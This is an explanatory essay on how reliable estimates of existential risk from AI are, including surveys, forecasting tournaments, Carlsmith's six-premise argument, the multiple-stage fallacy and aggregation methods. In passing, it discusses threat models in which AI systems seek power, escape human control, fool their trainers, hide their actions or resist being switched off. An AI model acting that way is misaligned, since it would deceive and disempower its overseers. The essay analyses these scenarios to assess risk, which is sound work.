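A survey at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned 89 people who came to a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The question was similar to the one that had produced a median of 5% among AI researchers, but it asked what would happen if AI development went unimpeded. The median was about 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, helped run the survey. The result is some evidence of how persuasive the event was, but very little evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

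Surveys of the public also produce different estimates. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, although the most common was about 1%. The tournament's organisers asked 912 college graduates a similar question, and the median answer was 2%.

### Why 241 language models are not 241 opinions

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question, word for word, that AI researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

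If each model had formed its own judgment, this agreement would be impressive. Independent errors tend to cancel, and the average of 241 independent answers with this spread would have a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. When errors are correlated, an average of *n* answers is only as good as an average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two errors. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives two. Nobody knows the true correlation, and the narrow spread doesn't reveal it, because an error that all the models share moves every answer in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged.

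The models are likely to share errors because they learned from overlapping text, which probably included the published surveys, and because their developers trained them to behave in similar ways. In 18% of cases, a model's short explanation mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk therefore doubts that the answers are independent judgments, and warns that AI systems may give people the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist. If five chatbots all answer "about 10%", they are probably drawing on much the same sources.

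More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk allows that more capable models may assess the danger more accurately, but they may also be reproducing more of what worried people have written.

Human experts can copy one another in the same way. titotal imagines a respected thinker who offers 5% as a rough guess in a report. Others base their own estimates on that number, and 5% soon looks like the moderate view of an entire field. Surveying more experts would then add little, since many of them would be repeating the original guess.

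### Percentages and odds

An experiment by the tournament's organisers gives reason to doubt small percentages used in expected-value calculations. The 912 college graduates had given median probabilities of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". According to the passage that titotal quotes from the organisers' report, the medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

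The estimated chance of extinction from AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. With 8.3 billion people alive, that lowers the expected number of deaths from 166 million to fewer than 300.

The most likely explanation is that most of these people had no definite probability in mind. People tend to use whole numbers on a percentage scale, and the smallest one above zero is 1. Somebody who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may therefore write 1% or 2% and mean only that the probability is very low. Odds have no such minimum, and the lightning example prompts people to think in hundreds of thousands. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

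The difference between the sets of answers shows that at least one set is wrong by several orders of magnitude, and that a survey answer of 1% or 2% may not reflect any real distinction between 1% and 0.001%. It doesn't show that the lower figures are right, because the examples may have pulled those answers down just as the percentage scale had held the others up.

The ratio between the two risks changed much less with the answer format. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. People may have a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other dangers but almost no sense of how likely any of them is. The argument for putting AI first depends on the absolute probability of an AI catastrophe, because it multiplies that probability by the stakes.

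Grace and colleagues think something similar could affect AI researchers, though their training with numbers may partly protect them. The problem should also be smaller for higher answers, since someone who says 20% is unlikely to mean one in a million.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
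| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half: 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Top quarter: 1% or more |
| College graduates, in percentages | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% | |
| College graduates, in odds with examples | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 1 in 30 million | |
| US public (Rethink Priorities) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | about 15% | Most common answer: about 1% |
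| Harvard audience (Kestin and Soares) | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development goes unimpeded | 70% | About 50% before the event |
| 241 language models (Kauk) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no date | 10% | Middle 90%: 3.5% to 15.8% |

### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore all such probabilities. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, a theory or a good forecasting record, and that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

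An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction from AI. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, supports part of this. Its participants disagreed more about dangers without a historical record, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, than about those with one, such as cybercrime.

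Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can use physics and observations of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often a large one occurs and what it would do. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. A forecaster can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it, but each of those is also a judgment.

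The remaining basis for believing these probabilities is trust in the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that we wouldn't believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year, because skill at predicting elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. They add that an ordinary record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They compare two forecasters on a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing this in the scores under the logarithmic rule. That rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability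 they gave to what actually happened. Under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

Their conclusion that nobody could ever detect this kind of exaggeration goes too far. In their example, F and G answer different questions, so luck in the choice of questions hides most of the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. More simply, if someone gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, that person is probably exaggerating, because if the true probabilities were 1%, at least one event would happen in 95% of such sets.

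The objection still applies to much smaller probabilities. The same check would need about 30,000 forecasts to catch a person who assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to events whose true probability is 1 in a million. Even a forecaster who passed it would have shown skill at predicting other rare events, not human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why estimates of AI risk may be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They say there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but set these aside because, they argue, those who want governments to restrict people's freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable position on when a government may use coercion, but correcting for errors in only one direction produces a biased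 estimate of the risk.

### What the numbers are good for

A staff member of the forecasting site Metaculus replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which raises the question of how much. Words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers, and a number at least makes the claim clear.

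To show how numbers can clarify a disagreement, the reply gives an example of two people who disagree about AI. One of them puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in 1,000 if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which this person thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These figures contradict one another. A 1% chance of an attack, multiplied by a one in 1,000 chance of extinction after it, implies a total chance of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's original estimate.

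This mistake supports the reply. Someone who calls the risk negligible and then says a major cyberattack would be alarming may hold the same inconsistent beliefs without anyone noticing. If they state their probabilities as numbers, a reader can find the inconsistency by multiplying them.

Forecasts can also record how opinion changes. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They had raised it to 45% by 28 January, and it reached 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports forecasting, but the question had a clear answer within eleven weeks, whereas nobody will be able to score forecasts of human extinction if it happens.

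The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one can assign a probability to a unique event, and they don't mind companies or academics doing so, but they object to governments relying on the result. The reply shows that numbers can help people reason and keep track of their opinions, but not that any particular estimate of extinction risk is about right.

### An unknown probability is not a low one

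Some sceptics argue that because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, we can carry on as if it won't happen. The blogger Scott Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy". If we have no idea what the probability is, we have no grounds for calling it low.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice comes close to assuming that the risk is low because it is unknown, though they don't say so. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they can be confident that restrictions would make matters worse if the forecasts are so unreliable. The reader also suggested that a good policy should help if the risk turns out to be high. That is a fair addition, and it may rule out some of the policies that look best when the risk is negligible.

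The opposite mistake, which titotal calls humility bias, is to give an extremely unlikely event too high a probability because you know little about it. Suppose someone asks Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a major eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer 700 times too high.

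Ignorance doesn't justify either a low probability or a moderate one, but someone who can't decide between two estimates can still combine them. Suppose you think the right figure is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Your overall credence should be the average, about 1 in 200, rather than 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, which is the midpoint if you count zeros. The higher estimate dominates the average unless you give it very little weight.

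The hard part is deciding how seriously to take the 1-in-100 estimate. If you give it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right, the average falls to about 1 in 90,000. You can also report a range instead of an average. Some formal methods do this with separate measures of Belief (how far the evidence supports a claim) and Plausibility (how far the evidence leaves it open).

### What the track records show

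By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that language models achieved on three standard tests, and the experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across these four outcomes, the superforecasters' average probability was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%.

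These four misses should count for less than four independent ones, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all of them wrong. The forecasters weren't sceptical about technology in general, since superforecasters and experts both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

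The next group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute also hopes to learn from the 2030 results whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction.

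When the Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of extinction risk, it found a correlation close to zero. This supports neither the inference that people who underestimated AI's progress have also underestimated its danger, nor the sceptics' argument that the 0.38% can be trusted because superforecasters have good records. But it is a weak test, since the participants were of similar skill and there were only 38 questions, few of them about AI.

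Faster progress should raise an estimate of extinction risk that depended on slow progress. Suppose a superforecaster said 0.38% partly because they saw only an even chance that dangerously powerful AI would exist early enough to cause extinction by 2100. If that now looks certain, the estimate should double to 0.76%. To reach 10%, the forecaster would also have to become much more pessimistic about whether people can control such a system, and scores on mathematics tests are poor evidence about that. Faster progress may leave less time to solve the control problem, which would justify some increase, but we can't infer its size from the track records.

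### "Over 10%" in public

In September 2026, a personal probability estimate of this kind became front-page news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly supported Coxon and gave his own estimate of over 10% within a decade. Many people saw this as a blunder, or as a way to advertise the power of the company's products shortly before it sold shares to the public.

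Axios says influential figures have made similar claims for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". But Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction, and Axios gives no date for either estimate. Hubinger's claim is stronger because it is about extinction and has a deadline. It also gives a probability far above the tournament's AI experts' 2022 median of 1.1% for extinction by 2050.

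The claim will be hard to test even when its deadline arrives. If humanity is still here in September 2036, someone who said 10% will have given that outcome a 90% chance, and someone who said one in a million will have given it almost 100%. The result will favour the sceptic's estimate by a ratio of only about ten to nine.

Inside an AI laboratory, Axios explains, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside hear it as a safety warning. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is slightly unfair, because we would expect Boeing's figure to come from tests and accident records, and Hubinger has no such evidence for his. Still, passengers who learned that the figure was only a personal judgment would remain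 worried and want to know what the head of safety had seen.

It makes sense to treat Hubinger's figure the same way. The opinion of someone who works on the problem every day is evidence, but the reasons behind it are better evidence because other people can examine them. If the 10% only means that nobody knows, one should neither multiply it by 8.3 billion lives nor replace it with zero. Even people who agree on a number can disagree about what it means. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her own P(doom) as 15% and described herself as an optimist.

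## Does breaking a scenario into steps make its probability more accurate?

A forecaster can show the reasons behind a figure such as 10% by breaking the scenario into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. Anyone who disagrees with the result can then see which step they dispute. It is less clear that the result will be more accurate, because people make predictable mistakes about chains of events, which can make a catastrophe look either too likely or too unlikely.

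### Why detailed stories seem likelier

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one alone. For example, a day with rain and a late train can't be more likely than a day with rain, because every day with both is also a day with rain. Adding a detail to a prediction therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

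People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

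They suspected that the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. So they asked 119 others to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read it that way, and 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When students could win $10 by betting on one of the statements, 56% bet on the less likely one. Training in statistics helped, but in one group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still made the mistake. Doctors did no better than the first students when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms. On average, 91% of them ranked a rare symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

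Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well a description fits, and use the answer as if it were a probability. Feminism fits Linda, so adding it improves the description. A plausible cause can improve a forecast in the same way. In July 1982, they asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the story with more in it seemed more than three times as likely. (These are geometric means, which average by ratios, so that the geometric mean of 1% and 100% is 10%.)

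AI researchers may have made the same mistake when, as a group, they thought a catastrophe from losing control of AI more likely than one from AI in general. Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, has warned about this mistake. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. In *Burdensome Details*, he interrupts an imaginary forecast of an arms race to ask how the speaker knows the other country will be China.

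Reassuring stories also depend on several things all happening. Someone may predict that AI systems will give clear warnings before they become dangerous, that companies will heed them, and that governments will agree on rules in time. If each of these has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole story has only a 34% chance, however convincing it sounds. That doesn't make catastrophe 66% likely, since things may also turn out well in some other way.

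### Mentioning a possibility makes it count for more

Naming some of the ways an event could happen can also raise people's estimates of its probability, even when no condition is added. Psychologists call this unpacking. Tversky and Kahneman found a small case of it when they reworded a statement about Linda to say that she is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. This covers the same cases as saying that she is a bank teller, but people gave the longer version an average rating of 3.9 out of 9, compared with 3.3 for the shorter one. The difference may not be due to unpacking alone, because some readers apparently took "whether or not" as a hint that Linda is inclined towards feminism.

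Another of their experiments suggests why people underestimate the probability of a broad description. They asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Other people estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Their median was 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and very few words come to mind when they think of "n" as the sixth letter.

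The same could happen with AI. A person who hears only the words "catastrophe from AI" may think of no way for it to happen and estimate too low a probability. After reading about engineered viruses, hacked power grids and machines that resist being switched off, the same person may give a much higher estimate without having learned anything about how likely these are. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, the average estimate was 2.2%. For a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California, it was 3.1%. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, because the first kind of flood includes the second, but the experiment doesn't show which. The second may have been too high, or the first may have been too low because nobody in that group thought of earthquakes.

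### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk from AI in steps is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and that this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly one that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. He divides the argument into premises and gives each one a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

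| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
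| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The table helps readers find where they disagree with Carlsmith. Someone who finds 5% absurdly high can look for the number that is too high, and may decide it is the fifth, the probability that a trillion dollars of damage leads to the end of human control. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less than the end of human control, and Carlsmith agrees that such damage need not lead to it.

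Modest changes to each probability in the table change the total a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives a product of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether the third premise deserves 30%, 40% or 50%, but two readers who differ by twenty points on each of the first five premises can disagree about the total risk by a factor of more than six. Changes to the lowest probabilities have the largest effect. Raising a premise from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth.

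Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. Small changes could have been enough, since raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh of its value brings the total to 10%. Accepting the first two premises as certain and leaving the other four alone has the same effect, and some readers may now want to do that after several years of rapid progress in AI.

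Carlsmith expected people to object that his method can bias the result. When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They may also avoid very high probabilities, so that every extra premise pulls the total down. As a partial check, he rewrote his six-premise argument with three premises, giving them 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. This is only weak evidence that six premises weren't too many, because he already knew the earlier result and was trying to be consistent with it.

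### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2%. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, he listed six stages Trump would have to survive, from an early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

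By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would survive the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Yudkowsky uses the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look very unlikely by listing many stages and multiplying together a modest probability for each.

One cause is that people don't learn enough from the earlier stages. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The probability of getting six heads in a row is one half, not 1 in 64, because the first toss tells you how all the others will land. Elections are less extreme, but a candidate who has won several primaries is evidently more popular than the sceptics thought, and so more likely to win the next one. Arbital suggests that even people who know this, as Silver did, don't adjust their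 estimates enough when they only imagine the early victories.

People also hesitate to give high probabilities. If a forecaster never goes above 90%, a chain of six certain steps will get a probability of no more than about 53%, and a chain of 20 no more than about 12%. Warnings about overconfidence can make this worse, because they make a forecaster who says 98% seem arrogant. A sceptic who wants a low overall probability can get one by adding steps.

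The remaining cause is that some stages may be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make a convention fight impossible, so he never had to go through the sixth.

The example is less damaging to Silver than it may seem. As Arbital acknowledges, Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was too low, because unlikely things happen. Market prices in March also reflected more than his having survived four stages. If we take the markets' 75% at face value for the last two stages together and keep Silver's figures for the first four, the original estimate should have been 4.7%, three times his unrounded figure. That is a substantial error, but Trump would still have been a long shot under the corrected forecast.

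Yudkowsky concludes from such cases that nobody should estimate probabilities in this way. But the multiplication itself is valid. For any three events,

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*) × P(*C*, given *A* and *B*).

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds whether or not the events influence one another. If the result is wrong, at least one of the inputs is wrong, or someone has used the result to answer a different question. The formula gives the probability of one particular path to an outcome. The total probability of the outcome also includes the probability of reaching it in every other way. Carlsmith makes this point about his own estimate and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

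Estimating the probability of catastrophe directly can also lead to errors. A direct estimate still implies something about the probabilities of the steps, and people may never notice that the implication is implausible. Carlsmith observes that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. The public's direct estimates are hardly more reliable, because they depended heavily on the answer format. It seems sensible to make both kinds of estimate and, if they disagree, to look for the step that explains the difference.

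Estimating the probability of a step properly requires assuming that the earlier steps have happened. For Carlsmith's fifth premise, which he gives 40%, this means assuming that AI systems have already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and that any earlier warnings were not enough to prevent it. A pessimist will say 40% is too low because a world that has failed this badly will probably fail again, while an optimist will say it is too high because nothing would unite governments faster than such a disaster. Both are conditioning correctly. Learning that the earlier steps have happened should often raise the probability of the next one, but not always.

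### An estimate of 2.6%

The same dispute came up again after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the probability that misaligned AI will kill or permanently disempower everyone at 2.6%. ("Misaligned" means that the AI has aims that conflict with those of the people who made it.) Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, quotes the calculation in a long reply. Put in terms of what has to go wrong, the steps are:

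1. People build superintelligent AI agents (90%).
2. Ordinary training methods fail to align them (30%).
3. More sophisticated methods fail too (30%).
4. The AI's earlier, unsuccessful attempts at harm don't lead people to shut it down (40%).
5. The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

The product, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, is about 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog calls a risk of that size insane and encourages readers to work on AI safety.

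Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy on all three counts. Bentham's Bulldog had expected this and replied that he estimated each figure on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. Harms answers that saying you have taken the earlier steps into account doesn't mean you have done it well enough.

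The third step is the best place to test this. If ordinary training has failed to align superintelligent systems, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expects, so the more sophisticated methods are more likely to fail too. The probability of the fourth step may also be higher, since systems that fool their trainers may be good at hiding what they are doing. Changing both probabilities to 60% raises the total from 2.6% to 7.8%. But showing that 60% is a better estimate than 30% requires an argument about AI, not just the name of a fallacy.

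Harms also lists routes to disaster that the five steps leave out. People might use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, a single rogue system might hold humanity to ransom even if all the others behave well, or people might gradually hand over so much control that they can't get it back. Bentham's Bulldog does give misuse a separate probability of about 8%, so his 2.6% covers only one kind of AI catastrophe. Quoting it as his probability of any kind of AI catastrophe would understate his estimate by a factor of about four.

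Harms also objects that the estimate is a poor argument against measures to prevent a catastrophe, because it already includes the chance that people will adopt them. The 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence includes the possibility of a worldwide ban, and the fourth step gives people a 60% chance of stopping in time. Someone deciding whether to support a ban needs to know how likely a catastrophe is without one.

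Breaking a scenario into stages can also make a disaster look too likely. Harms imagines dividing the next hundred years into single years and giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each, because 99% seems reasonable for a year about which one knows nothing. This implies a 63% chance that AI will kill everyone within the century. Humanity has to survive every year to survive the century, so slightly underestimating its chances in each one produces a very pessimistic forecast.

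### Many routes to the same disaster

Some advocates argue that the risk is high because AI could cause a catastrophe in many different ways, and only one of them has to happen. People do tend to overlook this. Tversky and Kahneman note that we easily believe a plan with many likely steps will succeed, and find it hard to believe it will fail, because it could fail in many ways that each seem unlikely.

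Suppose ten routes to catastrophe each have a probability of 5% and are independent, meaning that whether one occurs doesn't affect the probability of the others. The probability of avoiding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 40%, even though each route is unlikely.

If ten routes to catastrophe each have a 5% probability, the probability that at least one happens depends on how they overlap. Suppose all ten require AI systems to escape human control, which has a 10% chance of happening, and each route would then have a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe. Each route still has a 5% probability, but the total can't exceed 10%, because none of them can happen unless AI systems escape control. Without any information about the overlap, the total could be anywhere from 5%, if the routes all succeed or fail together, to 50%, if no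 two can happen together.

A long list of routes can also inflate a scenario's estimated probability, just as the sceptic's trick of adding stages can lower it. If someone lists 50 independent routes and gives each 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero, the estimated chance that at least one occurs is 39%, even if the true probability of each is one in a million.

How much the routes have in common is an empirical question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines several, including AI systems that pursue the wrong aims, deliberate misuse by people, failures within organisations and reckless competition between them. It gives no probability, but it sets out the steps each route must include: a dangerous event, its spread through society, failed attempts to stop it, and failed efforts to survive or recover. Each step needs its own evidence, because evidence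 for one doesn't count as evidence for the others.

This standard is demanding for both advocates and sceptics. Many supposed routes to extinction stop at a severe disaster. For example, a financial collapse or a regional war caused by AI could still leave billions of people alive. Sceptics who show that a particular story about a rogue AI is far-fetched have argued against only that story. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking one route reduces only the risk from that route, and that one has to look for alternatives and shared weaknesses before claiming anything about the total risk.

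### How 23% became 1.6%

Even when people agree on the steps, their estimates differ, and the method used to combine those estimates can change the answer more than tenfold. One example is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Bates, a health economist, for a competition run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund. It concerns the probability that an out-of-control artificial general intelligence will cause a catastrophe, assuming that somebody builds one. Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps for a survey, which 42 people interested in AI risk completed.

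When survey respondents were asked directly for the probability of catastrophe, their combined answer was 23.2%. Multiplying their combined answers for the six steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Breaking the scenario into steps lowered the estimate, as critics of the method would predict, but only by about a fifth for all respondents and a quarter for the experts.

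Bates then combined the answers differently. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six together, and it repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or more. Bates summarised them with a kind of geometric mean and got 1.6%.

Low results are common because a single low answer is enough to make the product low, and high answers don't cancel it out as they would in a sum. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. If four steps are at 60% and the fifth is at 10%, the product is already 1.3%, and a sixth step can't raise it even at 100%.

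This much is correct, but it doesn't follow that the risk is 1.6%. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 results is 9.65%, which is the better summary for anyone who can't tell which result is right. For example, suppose two bags each hold 100 balls, with one red ball in the first and 39 in the second. If you toss a coin to choose a bag and then draw a ball from it, your chance of getting a red one is the ordinary average, 20%. Bates's method, which takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts it back into a probability, gives 7%. Anyone who believed the 7% would refuse to pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the ball is red, although such tickets pay out $2 on average.

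Bates defends the approach with an example from the search for alien life, where the method originated. If God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but finding none would not be surprising. This is a good reason to distrust an average number of civilisations when the question is whether any exist, but it is not a good reason to distrust an average probability, which already measures how likely something is to happen.

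When several forecasters estimate the same thing, there are respectable arguments for combining their answers by taking the geometric mean of the odds. But each of Bates's 5,000 results is a mixture of answers from up to six people, not one forecaster's opinion. It may combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containing a dangerous system. If people who are pessimistic about one tend to be pessimistic about the other, the mixtures misrepresent what anyone believes. Any bias in the survey answers also carries over into the simulation, which assumes that catastrophe has to pass through all six steps and so leaves out every other route. Bates accepts that uncertainty about the steps themselves would need another study.

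Bates cares less about the 1.6% than about the range of results behind it. If the risk is probably very small but could be enormous, it may be more useful to find out which than to argue about the average. In the simulations, whether the total was low or high depended most on the answers about containing a misaligned AI, so Bates recommends more research on containment. This may be good advice, but although the essay talks about safe and dangerous worlds, the range measures how much 42 people disagreed with one another, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

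## How far should a large claim on thin evidence be discounted?

An estimate can be much too high even if nobody has made an obvious mistake. People who compare many causes and support the one with the highest expected value are especially likely to rely on an estimate that is too high, so they have reason to discount large claims based on little evidence. But doubt can also make a danger look greater. When someone calculates that a disaster is almost impossible, the chance that the calculation is flawed may be far higher than the probability it produced.

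### Why the top estimate disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero.

Suppose an analyst estimates the value of ten projects that are all worth nothing. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between −1 and 1. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be 1.54, by luck alone. The analyst recommends that project, expects about 1.5 from it and gets nothing. With only three projects, the average disappointment is 0.85, so comparing more options makes the problem worse.

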